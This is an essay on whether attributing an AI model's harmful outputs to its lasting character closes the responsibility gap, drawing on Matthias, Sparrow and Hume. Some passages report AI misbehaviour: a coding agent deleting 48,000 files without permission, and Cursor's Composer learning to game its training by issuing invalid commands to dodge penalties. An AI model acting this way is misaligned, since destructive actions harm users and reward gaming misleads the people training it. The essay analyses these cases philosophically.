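# Character-Based Responsibility and the AI Responsibility Gap

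## Responsibility, blame and how a model produces an output

A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for blame but no person or thing is a proper target for it. Philosophers of technology worry that machines that learn create such gaps. The makers of such a machine may not have foreseen or controlled what it did, and the machine may not be a fit target for blame. For these reasons, Andreas Matthias (2004) and Robert Sparrow (2007) concluded that in some cases nobody is to blame.

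One possible answer to the responsibility gap draws on David Hume's idea that blame is directed at a person's lasting character and only indirectly at single acts. If a trained AI model has something like a character, the blame for a harmful output may belong to that character, or it may belong instead to the company that trained the model to have it.

A true responsibility gap, in which nobody is to blame, differs from a case where people are to blame but it is hard to find them or divide the blame among them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a book chapter arguing that AI need not create a gap at all, gives two cases that people mistake for gaps. If you step in chewing gum on the street, you will probably never find out who dropped it, but that person is still to blame. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died,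 and so many people had contributed (a crewman asleep while the doors stood open, someone who never checked the doors, the ship's designers) that it was very hard to work out how much blame each bore. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It is common in computing too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s because of software errors, inadequate testing and poor follow-up of accident reports.

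### Five senses of "responsible"

*Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009) describes a woman who comes home to find her parked car badly damaged and learns from a neighbour that he drove into it. The case can illustrate all five senses of responsibility that matter for AI.

The neighbour is *causally* responsible, since his driving helped cause the damage, but this alone does not show that he is to blame. A young child can also cause damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect.

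*Attributability* is responsibility in the sense that an act expresses what the agent is like or values. The damage reveals something about the neighbour if he rammed the car in revenge, or if he was looking at his phone because he has never cared much about other people's property. If he had an unforeseeable fit at the wheel, the damage reveals nothing about him, and Duff would not count him as having acted at all.

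*Answerability* means that others can ask the agent to justify the act. The owner can expect an explanation from her neighbour before she knows whether he was at fault, and she can hold it against him if he shrugs and walks off. He may have a justification (a small boy ran into the road, and the parked car was the only other place to steer) or an excuse (the steering failed, although he maintains his car conscientiously). Duff points out that people ordinarily have to answer even for pure accidents. For example, a guest who was pushed into a vase still owes the host an account of how it broke.

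*Accountability* follows if the answer is inadequate. If the neighbour was not paying attention, or swerved to spare a snail, the owner may fairly blame him and demand that he make amends. Duff calls this stage "liability" in both morals and law, but it is less confusing to use that word only for the law.

*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or to be punished, and it need not involve moral fault. A court might order the neighbour to pay for the repairs. Legislatures can also make people criminally liable without fault. Duff cites an English offence of being "found drunk in any highway", of which a man is guilty even if police officers carried him there. Under a British drugs statute of 1964, someone who reasonably believed a packet contained baking powder was guilty of possession if it held a prohibited drug. Duff thinks such convictions are unjust because they condemn people who did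 nothing to deserve it, but they show that someone can be legally liable without being morally to blame. A court could make a company pay for what its AI system did, but this would not narrow the responsibility gap.

Philosophers dispute how the three moral senses of responsibility fit together. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that they are three distinct kinds of responsibility. He gives the example of a mother who judges her serial-killer son worthless but cannot stop caring for him. He thinks her caring is attributable to her because it reflects who she is, but she is not answerable for it because she has no reasons to offer. Smith (2012), in a reply with the same title, argued that the mother does have reasons, which lie in the history she shares with her son. A woman who gave up her son at birth and never saw him again would presumably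 not feel the same way. Smith holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that the test is whether it would make sense to ask a person to justify the thing in question, as it would not for their height.

Attributionists hold that attributability is enough for accountability. On their view, if a bad act expresses what you are like, others may blame you for it, even if you had a terrible upbringing or could not control what they blame you for. Critics reply that this reduces blame to a negative evaluation. Gary Watson, who drew the contrast between attributability and accountability, thought that holding people to account raises questions of fairness that do not arise when we merely say what an act shows about them.

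This is almost the whole issue for AI. If the attributionists are right, showing that a harmful output expresses a model's character would mostly close the responsibility gap, but if Watson is right, a model could have a thoroughly bad character and still not be fair to blame.

### Control and knowledge

On an act-based account, a person is to blame for particular acts done with enough control and knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually treat these two conditions as each necessary and together sufficient for responsibility. Some list freedom from outside compulsion as a third condition rather than as part of control. In Duff's vase example, the guest lacks control if a child charges down the hall and knocks him into the vase, and lacks knowledge if someone has just put it behind the door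 he is opening.

The knowledge condition is the harder of the two to define. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him unless it is his own fault, because he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a sign above the button. Philosophers also disagree about how much he must foresee to be responsible. Some require him to believe that this kind of harm might follow, others only that somebody might get hurt, and many require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The choice matters for AI developers, who often know that their system will sometimes go wrong without knowing when or how.

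If John's ignorance is innocent, he has an *excuse*, meaning that he is generally open to blame but not for this act. A toddler who pressed the same button would have what Watson called an *exemption*, because nobody can reasonably demand better of a toddler. The argument for a responsibility gap requires that the developers have an excuse and the machine has an exemption.

On a character-based account, blame is directed at an agent's lasting traits, and acts count as expressions of those traits. A blunder can therefore count against a careless man even if he neither chose nor foresaw it, as long as it came from his carelessness.

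### From weights to an output

Whether either account fits an AI system depends partly on how the system comes to do one thing and not another. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a step-by-step description. A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training is over. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

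p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that somebody chooses. Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a toy customer-support system with only four possible next tokens, each of which starts a different action.

| Next token | Raw score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
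| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The software then draws a number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, anything below 0.637 gives "look up the order", and anything above about 0.981 gives "deny the request". So the same request to the same model ends in a denial in roughly 19 of 1,000 draws. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. A model's *output distribution* is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible outputs for a given input. A *sample* is one output drawn from that distribution, and a user sees only one sample per run.

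Two samples from a chatbot may differ only in wording. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools. Its output can be a command that other software carries out, and the result becomes part of the next input, so small differences grow as the loop runs. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects active accounts on one run and both active and pending accounts on another. The two queries differ by a few tokens but return different sets of customers.

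The weights are the same in all three temperature columns, yet the chance of a denial ranges from about 1 in 1,000 to 79 in 1,000. How often a model does something therefore depends on the settings and the instructions in the input as well as on its weights, and different parties may control these. The *developer* is the organization that trains a model, and the *deployer* is the one that puts it to use. The deployer can't always set the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, written for programmers who use Anthropic's model through its service, warns that the setting has no effect on the model.

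Under controlled conditions, a network gives the same probabilities for the same input, and if the software also reuses the same sequence of pseudo-random numbers, it produces the same output token for token. Conditions are rarely that controlled in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers gave an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. The 1,000 outputs included 80 different texts. They were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

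The texts differed because the load on the server varied. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded. When the researchers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The words a user gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which makes it hard to say that anyone controls that particular output.

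This kind of noise has limits. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured it in token probabilities on several kinds of chip and found it significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but negligible near 0 or 1, so a very unlikely token stays very unlikely. Because a single output can vary from run to run while the distribution behind it stays fairly steady, Hydari and Iqbal advise measuring an agent's behavior over many runs.

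### The agent that deletes files

In this invented example, a developer trains a model and builds it into a coding agent that can read, write and delete files on a user's computer. Before release, the developer runs the agent 1,000 times on ordinary programming tasks, and in 3 runs it deletes the user's files without permission. When the developer repeats those three tasks, the agent usually leaves the files alone, so the tasks themselves don't explain the deletions. A deployer then offers the agent to its customers, and it deletes one customer's files.

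Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported in September that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then produced an apology. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributed the deletion to junctions, which are folders that point to other folders.

Three deletions in 1,000 runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 to almost 9 in 1,000. If it is 3 in 1,000, any one customer's run will almost certainly be harmless, but the chance of at least one deletion across 1,000 customers' runs is about 95 percent.

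On an act-based account, we judge the one run that destroyed the customer's files. Nobody at the developer or the deployer chose that deletion, and nobody could have identified that run in advance. On a character-based account, we judge the tendency behind the deletion. A *disposition* is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, and a model's *character* here means the pattern of dispositions it shows across many prompts and runs. The model also had the tendency to delete during the 997 test runs that ended well, and it was no worse on the day of the accident than on the day before.

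When harm results from a model's output that nobody chose or could have foreseen on that occasion, does attributing the output to the model's lasting character identify a proper target for blame, or only shift the blame to the developers who shaped that character?

The gap may stay open, because a model can have a character and still be exempt from blame, as a toddler is, while its developers keep their excuse. Or the model's character may fill the gap, so that people can properly blame the model for what it is like. Or the blame may move to the developers, who made the character and, in the invented case, had the test results. If this objection, called *relocation*, holds, the model's character only points to the people who built it. Or there may never have been a gap, because some human being had enough control and knowledge all along and could be identified without considering the model's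 character.

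## The argument that nobody is to blame

With an ordinary machine, it is usually clear who is to blame. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are to blame, but if the candle explodes in normal use, the manufacturer is. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias attributes this difference to control. Users know from the operating manual (or from common knowledge, in the case of a candle) what the product will do, which puts them in control of it. If it behaves differently, they lose that control and the blame passes to the manufacturer.

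Occasionally nobody is to blame for an accident. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm obscures the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We wouldn't blame the technician or anyone else, and society would share the cost through taxes or insurance. Matthias accepts this but worries that learning machines will make such cases increasingly common while society comes to depend on the machines.

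### From coder to creator

In numbered steps, his argument is as follows.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts, been free to decide, and had suitable alternatives to choose from.
2. A machine that learns while it operates changes the rules by which it acts. Its makers cannot predict these changes, which depend on the people and surroundings the machine meets.
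3. Its makers cannot read off what it has learned either. A neural network contains no list of facts or rules, so they can only test it and watch what it does.
4. Its operators often cannot supervise it, because it works too fast, has information that they lack, or runs where no expert is available.
5. For some of what the machine does, therefore, neither its makers nor its operators had enough control.
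6. It would therefore be unjust to hold any of them responsible for those things.

Banning such machines would avoid the problem, but Matthias thinks most people would not accept a ban. In his view, programs simple enough for someone to verify cannot explore planets, control traffic or diagnose diseases.

The steps about learning and opacity rest on a short history of programming, in which the programmer goes from "coder" to "creator of software organisms". At first the programmer wrote every statement, could inspect the whole program at any time, and was rightly to blame for every error. With expert systems, which draw conclusions from stored rules, programmers gave up control over the order in which steps run, but they could still read and correct the rules. With neural networks, they could no longer read what the system knew. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and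 error, can also remove the line between training and use. Errors in use are then part of the method, and the programmer has to permit them. In genetic programming, a simulated evolution writes the program. Autonomous agents act where their makers may not see a fault until much later.

In one of Matthias's four cases, a Mars rover stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these to avoid difficult ground. The rover falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that caused the fall, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover relied on pictures it had collected on Mars.

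A learning elevator in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the elevator had adjusted its own parameters to the building's traffic. Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be to blame for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but he treats that as a separate issue.

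Matthias describes a robot pet, an advanced version of Sony's AIBO, that learns galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child. He asks whether the manufacturer, the parents who switched it on, or nobody is to blame.

The cancer classifier fits the argument less well. In places without a senior pathologist, it checks microscope images for lung cancer cells. Its builders made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms, and one of these harms a healthy patient. Matthias doesn't describe the classifier as learning during use, and the programmer chose which way it would err. Matthias clears the programmer because this was the better choice and everyone knew the system's limits. That is a justification for taking a risk, and it would apply equally to a machine that never learned.

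Matthias concludes that we must attribute the errors of learning machines to "the machine itself and not to its designer or operator", but he never asks whether anyone could blame the machine. In a footnote he sets aside the debate about whether artificial systems are really intelligent, on the ground that the gap "concerns the human part of the human–machine relationship". His argument therefore supports the claim that no human is to blame, but to conclude that nobody is to blame, he would also have to show that the machine is not to blame.

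### Control over what?

Critics have attacked the premise that responsibility requires control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the case of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment, but most people would probably still hold her responsible because she knew this might happen and drove anyway. The chapter applies the same reasoning to the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the person who rides in a self-driving car. They can't know when or where an accident will happen, but they know, or ought to know, what kinds of accident are possible.

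The epilepsy case shows that someone can be responsible without having control at the moment of the harm. Matthias could answer that the driver is to blame for driving, as the elevator company might be for selling elevators without a warning, and that this differs from being to blame for the particular accident. But that is hard to believe in the driver's case, since the cyclist would surely blame the driver for the injury. It is also hard to believe in the case of the robot pet, because someone could foresee that a robot running around an apartment might hit a child without foreseeing that it would gallop. The chapter accepts that there may still be a gap when the consequences really are unforeseeable, so the dispute is partly about how often that happens.

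The death of Elaine Herzberg suggests that people can be too quick to see a responsibility gap. In 2018 she became the first person to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Löhr recounts in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that many philosophers took her death as an example of such a gap. The human driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. A guilty plea doesn't settle who was morally to blame, but it makes the case a poor example of a harm for which nobody was to blame.

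### The weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) considers whether the machine could be to blame. An aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The weapon made no targeting error and did not misunderstand its orders. It had reasons, though bad ones. Perhaps guarding prisoners would have been too great a burden, or it wanted to frighten onlookers or avenge other robots. Sparrow explains that an observer would ascribe these reasons to the machine, which may only be running a calculation that weighs battlefield factors. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

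Sparrow cares about the answer because he thinks a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe our enemies at least that much respect, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* replies that people can honor the dead without finding a culprit, for example by holding a funeral. A funeral affirms the dead soldier's worth but does not tell the relatives why the soldier died.

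Sparrow considers the programmers first. If they were negligent, they are to blame. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes over the responsibility. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do "once they have left their care".

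The commander is harder to clear of blame. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells may land off target, accepts that risk, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow agrees that a commander who uses an autonomous weapon is responsible in the same way if the weapon is merely unpredictable. He thinks the comparison fails once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence what it does without determining it. In his view, as weapons become more autonomous, it eventually stops being fair to blame the commander, but he does not say how we could tell that a weapon has reached that point.

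That leaves the weapon itself, which Sparrow rules out because he thinks nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer. The weapon then belongs to a middle region between simple tools and full moral agents. People are responsible for the harm they cause with simple tools, and full moral agents are responsible for their own actions. An agent in the middle region has too much autonomy for us to attribute its actions to the people who set it in motion, but not enough to be responsible for them itself.

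Sparrow illustrates the middle region with child soldiers. Children make decisions of their own, so the officers who send them into battle do not fully control them. But children do not understand the full moral significance of killing, so they are not proper targets of punishment either. This difficulty can arise even when children are reliable, and Sparrow remarks that a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular person than a bomb dropped from a great height. When armies of children kill civilians, he writes, nobody is responsible for the deaths. We could blame the officers anyway, but he thinks this would sometimes be unfair to them. He concludes that it is wrong to send weapons of this kind to war.

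*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* draws the opposite lesson from the same example. If a child soldier kills innocent civilians, most of us would blame the officer who handed over the gun. That seems right, but it may not tell us much about machines. An officer who arms a child has already done something terrible, and our anger at that may explain why we also blame the officer for the deaths. A commander who deploys a weapon that usually hits the right target more often than the alternatives has not obviously done anything wrong by deploying it.

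### "By their own nature"

Sparrow's reasons for clearing the humans of blame depend on what he means by autonomy. An autonomous agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect its ends. A fully autonomous agent has also "in some sense, chosen" those ends by reasoning about its own past experience. Sparrow contrasts this with agents whose actions are determined by other people's ends or "by their own nature".

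The second contrast excludes a character-based answer from the start. On that answer, a harmful output counts against a model because it came from the model's lasting dispositions. On Sparrow's definition, an agent that acts from dispositions it did not choose is determined by its own nature, and so is neither autonomous nor responsible. Stronger evidence that a model's character produced the harm would therefore make the model less appropriate to blame. Sparrow does not argue for this part of the definition. He reasonably says that a full account of autonomy would require solving problems about the will that have puzzled philosophers for centuries, but this means he assumes the character-based account is false without refuting it.

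The definition also creates a problem for his own argument. He clears the programmer of blame because the weapon is autonomous. But if a model's nature determines what it does, the model is not autonomous by his definition, and he can't use that reason to clear the people who gave it that nature.

He can avoid this only by using a lower standard in the middle region, and he does. There, an agent needs only internal states that "function as ends", whether or not it chose them. So the humans escape blame when the machine meets this lower standard, but the machine deserves blame only when it meets a much higher one. The gap covers machines that meet the lower standard but not the higher. With a single standard there would be no gap, because any machine autonomous enough to excuse its makers would be autonomous enough to deserve blame itself. The example of child soldiers gives some support for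 using two standards. But anyone who thinks that acting from your own character is enough for blame will reject the higher standard, and anyone who thinks that a made character belongs to its makers will reject the lower one.

### Models that do not learn in use

Matthias's elevator changes its parameters while it carries passengers, but most of today's language models don't change theirs while people use them. According to *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, developers train a model, freeze its weights, test it and then release it, and the released model does not learn from its conversations with users. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is retrieving notes stored outside the model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a chatbot to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot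 form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

Developers and their customers have good reasons to keep the weights fixed. As *In-Cell Learning* (2026) explains, benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one set of weights. If the weights change, nobody has tested or approved the model that people are using.

Models like these do not rewrite their own rules during use, so the argument's premise is false for them, and their developers cannot use the elevator manufacturer's excuse that the machine changed after it left the factory. In the invented case of the agent that deletes files, the customer got exactly the model that the developer had tested.

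Learning in use has partly returned, however, through means such as external memory. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave customer-service agents for a simulated bank an external memory, without changing the model's weights. After each task, the agent found out whether it had succeeded and wrote down a short rule that it could look up later. With only this feedback, an agent running on the model Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as the same agent without the memory. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often, and it solved 22 of 84 tasks that it had never managed before.

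A system can therefore come to behave in ways the model's developer never tested. But the rules in its memory are in plain language, so people can read them to see what the agent has learned and delete the bad ones, which nobody could do with the parameters of Matthias's elevator.

The other route is frequent retraining. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Composer picked up two habits that nobody intended. Cursor had been discarding training examples that contained invalid commands, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing such commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written.

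This is very similar to the case of the robot that discovers galloping. But Cursor's staff designed the rewards, they test each version before release, and they corrected both habits by changing the training. In Matthias's story, no human intervenes between what the elevator learns and what it does to its passengers.

The premise about opacity still holds, because fixed weights are no easier to read than changing ones. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which applies Matthias's idea to chatbots that give personal advice, attributes the gap to this kind of problem rather than to learning during use. Developers can say that a model tends to favor certain answers, but they can't easily say why it produced a particular word. Opacity alone is a weak excuse, though, since a drug company may not know how its drug works but can still run trials.

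The premise about supervision has become stronger. The coding agent described earlier deleted thousands of files faster than anyone could have stepped in. Sparrow foresaw something similar for weapons. The manager of an American army robotics program told him that a human being would approve every decision to fire. Sparrow expected this rule to last only until battles became too fast for human reactions, because an army that kept it would then be at a disadvantage.

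Today's models are also unpredictable because each output depends on a random draw, a source of unpredictability that plays no part in Matthias's argument. This randomness doesn't support Sparrow's argument, because he says that "mere randomness" does not make a machine autonomous. If an agent occasionally deletes files because of an unlucky draw, the deployer looks much like an officer who fires artillery knowing that some shells will go astray, and Sparrow holds that officer responsible.

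For today's models, the argument supports a narrower conclusion than Matthias wanted. Often nobody can predict, explain or stop a particular output, but developers can measure how often a fixed model behaves in a certain way. Whether this makes them responsible is a separate question, and Matthias denies in a footnote that statistics can settle it.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people have used the term "responsibility gap" for four different problems. They think Matthias dealt with only one of these, the gap in culpability.

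| Gap | What is missing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for a wrong | A crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis |
| Public accountability | The explanation that public bodies owe to citizens | A government that bases its decisions on a private company's system |
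| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, or their ability and will to fulfill it | Managers who look only at the technical benefits of a system |

In the terms introduced earlier, their culpability is accountability, and their moral accountability is closer to answerability.

The gaps have different causes, and machine learning is only one of them. An automated car involves a driver, a manufacturer, several software companies, regulators, and other drivers whose data went into its training. Any of them may have a good excuse, as often happens in large bureaucracies and corporations that use no AI. The public accountability gap exists largely because officials who used to meet citizens and decide their cases have lost much of their discretion to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies that voters cannot question.

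Some philosophers think that we can live with a gap in culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by Simpson and Müller, who point out that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller think AI failures for which nobody is to blame are also acceptable if the risks are as low as is technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are tolerable, but object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas its meaning for AI is still disputed.

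Löhr describes a gap similar to the one in moral accountability, but about what chatbots say. If a friend wrongly tells you that a film starts at eight, they owe you in particular an apology or an excuse, but it is not clear that anyone does if a chatbot tells you this. Löhr argues that the owner cannot simply take responsibility in the chatbot's place, because we can't make sense of the conversation without treating the chatbot as the one who made the claim. He would rather broaden the concept of responsibility to cover chatbots than conclude that they don't really make statements.

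Attributing harm to a model's character would affect these gaps differently. It could close the culpability gap, if a model is the kind of thing that people can properly blame. It would help the doctor only a little, because she could tell her patient that the system tends to raise false alarms but not why it raised this one. A citizen who has wrongly lost a benefit needs an official who can explain the decision and reverse it, and learning that the software has a harsh character would not provide one. The gap in active responsibility might even grow. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that limiting the harm her products do is not her job, and a theory on which the model is to blame would give her another reason to believe it.

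## The theory that blame is directed at character

Sparrow thinks an agent is not responsible for its actions if its own nature determines them. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held almost the opposite view, that a bad act counts against you only if it came from your nature.

In *The same subject continu'd*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume observes that actions are "temporary and perishing". A punch is over in a second, but we go on blaming the man who threw it. Hume thinks something must connect the punch to the man, and that it can only be a cause in his character or disposition. Without such a cause, the punch may still have been wrong, but "the person is not responsible for it".

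This claim rests on a theory of how emotions work. Hume describes blame as a faint kind of hatred, using "hatred" broadly to include contempt and a loss of goodwill. *Hume on Characters, Virtues, and "Durable Principles of the Mind"* (Chamberlain, 2026) explains the mechanism with Hume's example of a prince who owns a beautiful palace. The palace gives people pleasure, and they come to esteem the prince for it only because they associate it with him. Blame works the same way, but with pain. When an act hurts someone and we trace it to something in the agent's mind, our displeasure at the act becomes blame for the agent.

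### Why a chance act is nobody's fault

Many people think that we can be responsible for our choices only if nothing causes them. Hume argues that this would make responsibility impossible.

1. We blame a person for an act only because of some connection between the two.
2. The connection has to be causal, meaning that the act came from the person's motives and character.
3. An act that happened by chance has no cause, so it did not come from the person.
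4. Nobody is therefore to blame for a chance act.

If all our actions happened by chance, a man would be "as pure and untainted" after a horrid crime as on the day he was born, and a planned murder would count against him no more than an accident.

Hume still thinks that responsibility requires freedom, but he means freedom from force. In his later *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, he defines liberty as the power to act or not act as we choose, which belongs to everyone who is not "a prisoner and in chains".

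The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will* raises a problem for this argument. Hume also held that causation is only a regular pattern, in which events of one kind follow events of another. If he is right, the only link between a man's malice and his punch is that such punches regularly follow such malice, and it is not obvious that this connects the punch to him any better than chance would. The problem depends on Hume's theory of causation, so someone who thinks that causes really produce their effects can still accept what he says about chance.

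Chamberlain points out a more serious limitation. The argument shows that a blameworthy act must have a cause in the person's mind, but not that this cause must last for years. A desire to hurt someone that lasts only minutes is also such a cause. Chamberlain thinks Hume knew this, and that the "durable principles of the mind" on which he bases blame can be short-lived. Suppose Jean deliberately hurts David. David infers that she felt contempt for him before and after she did it, had a belief about how best to hurt him, and was pleased when it worked. These thoughts and feelings outlast the act long enough for David to connect his pain with Jean's mind, but they need not be a trait.

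Most scholars disagree with Chamberlain and take Hume's durable principles to be character traits. They can point to Hume's remark that such principles "extend over the whole conduct, and enter into the personal character". If Chamberlain is right, Hume can easily explain why we blame a mild man who commits one crime of passion, since the murderous desire was itself a vice. But then Hume's view is much closer to an act-based account, because we blame the man for his state of mind at the time.

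### Excuses

Hume finds further support in the excuses that people accept. If blame is directed at character, a good excuse should show that the act did not reveal a bad character, and he thinks the familiar excuses show this.

We don't blame people for harm they cause by accident or in ignorance, because the causes of such acts are "only momentary". We blame people less for hasty acts than for planned ones, because a hasty temper shows itself only occasionally and does not affect the rest of the character. If someone throws you down the stairs and you land on a stranger, your fall reveals nothing about your character. Repentance "wipes off every crime", especially if the person visibly reforms. Hume reasons that an act makes someone a criminal only because it is proof of something criminal in the mind, and that it stops being proof once the mind has changed.

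Repentance separates Hume's theory most clearly from an act-based account. Nothing a thief does later can change how much control or knowledge he had when he stole, so on an act-based account he remains just as blameworthy, even if we decide to forgive him. Hume's view that reform removes blame seems right for small offences by people who have since grown up. It is much harder to accept for murder, because most people would still blame a reformed murderer for the murder, even though he may deserve our trust.

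Hume does not always require a bad intention either. He thinks we dislike people for their folly, although nobody means to be foolish.

Voluntary control may still have a place in Hume's theory. Millican, in *Hume on Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes responsibility for an act from culpability for it. Suppose a gangster points a gun at you and orders you to open your employer's cash register, which has a thumbprint lock. If you press your thumb to the lock, you are responsible for opening the register because you chose to do it, but you are not culpable because giving in was right, or at least permissible. If the gangster forces your thumb onto the lock, opening the register is not your act. On Millican's reading, an act is yours because you control it, and the character it reveals determines whether it reflects well or badly on you.

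### The Character Thesis and three objections

Kauppinen (2015), in *Character and Blame in Hume and Beyond*, draws from Hume what he calls the Character Thesis: "Blame targets a person's character, as manifested by bad thoughts, words, and actions." He describes rushing for a train at New York's Penn Station with a toddler and a baby in a pram. Someone pushed an elderly woman in a wheelchair into the elevator ahead of them, leaving no room for the pram, and Kauppinen swore. If this was completely out of character, you might condemn what he did without thinking less of him.

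The words "as manifested" matter, because they mean that nobody is to blame for a bad trait that never shows itself.

Kauppinen finds two reasons in Hume for accepting the thesis. One is that we would not associate an act with a person if it did not come from something in them. The other is that blame can discourage people from acting badly again, and even change what they are like, which is pointless if the act was a one-off. But Hume does not think blame is justified only when it does good, since he allows that we can blame the dead.

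One objection to this theory is that people are to blame only for what they can voluntarily control, and they cannot control their characters. Hume accepts that we have little control over our characters, which he thinks depend largely on things like upbringing, occupation and government. (He also saw that if the causes of a character go back far enough, its maker may share the guilt.) But he denies that blame requires control, since we find fault with people for being rash, negligent or gullible without first asking how they became so. Kauppinen explains that, in Hume's view, control seems so important because moralists and lawmakers want to improve people's behavior, and praise and punishment can only change what people are able to change. They therefore concentrated on voluntary acts and came to believe that nothing else deserves blame.

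This reply only partly succeeds. We do criticize people for traits they did not choose, but we also criticize singers for having weak voices. Hume's critics complain that he makes vice a matter of bad luck, like ugliness. To answer them, he would have to show that we blame gullible people and don't just think gullibility is a bad trait. Kauppinen thinks Hume can do this, because the feelings Hume describes include contempt and a loss of goodwill, which are more than a low opinion.

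**Outcomes depend on luck.** Kauppinen takes an example from Adam Smith in which two men each recklessly throw a stone over a wall. One stone lands harmlessly and the other kills someone. The men may have the same character, yet people blame the second man far more, and the law punishes him far more. Hume could insist that the two are equally to blame, but this would be awkward because he bases his theory on how people actually blame one another. Kauppinen leaves the problem unsolved and remarks that most other theories face it too. An act-based account does, because the two men also had the same control and knowledge.

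We may blame a kind person for saying something cruel at a crowded station, even though cruelty is not part of their character. A defender of Hume can reply that the remark did reflect the person's character. The person "always had it in her" to be cruel on a bad day, and someone kinder would have kept quiet. Kauppinen compares this to a married person getting drunk and kissing a colleague at a party. If the drink released a desire the person had been holding back, the kiss reveals something about them. If there was no such desire, we put at least some of the blame on the drink.

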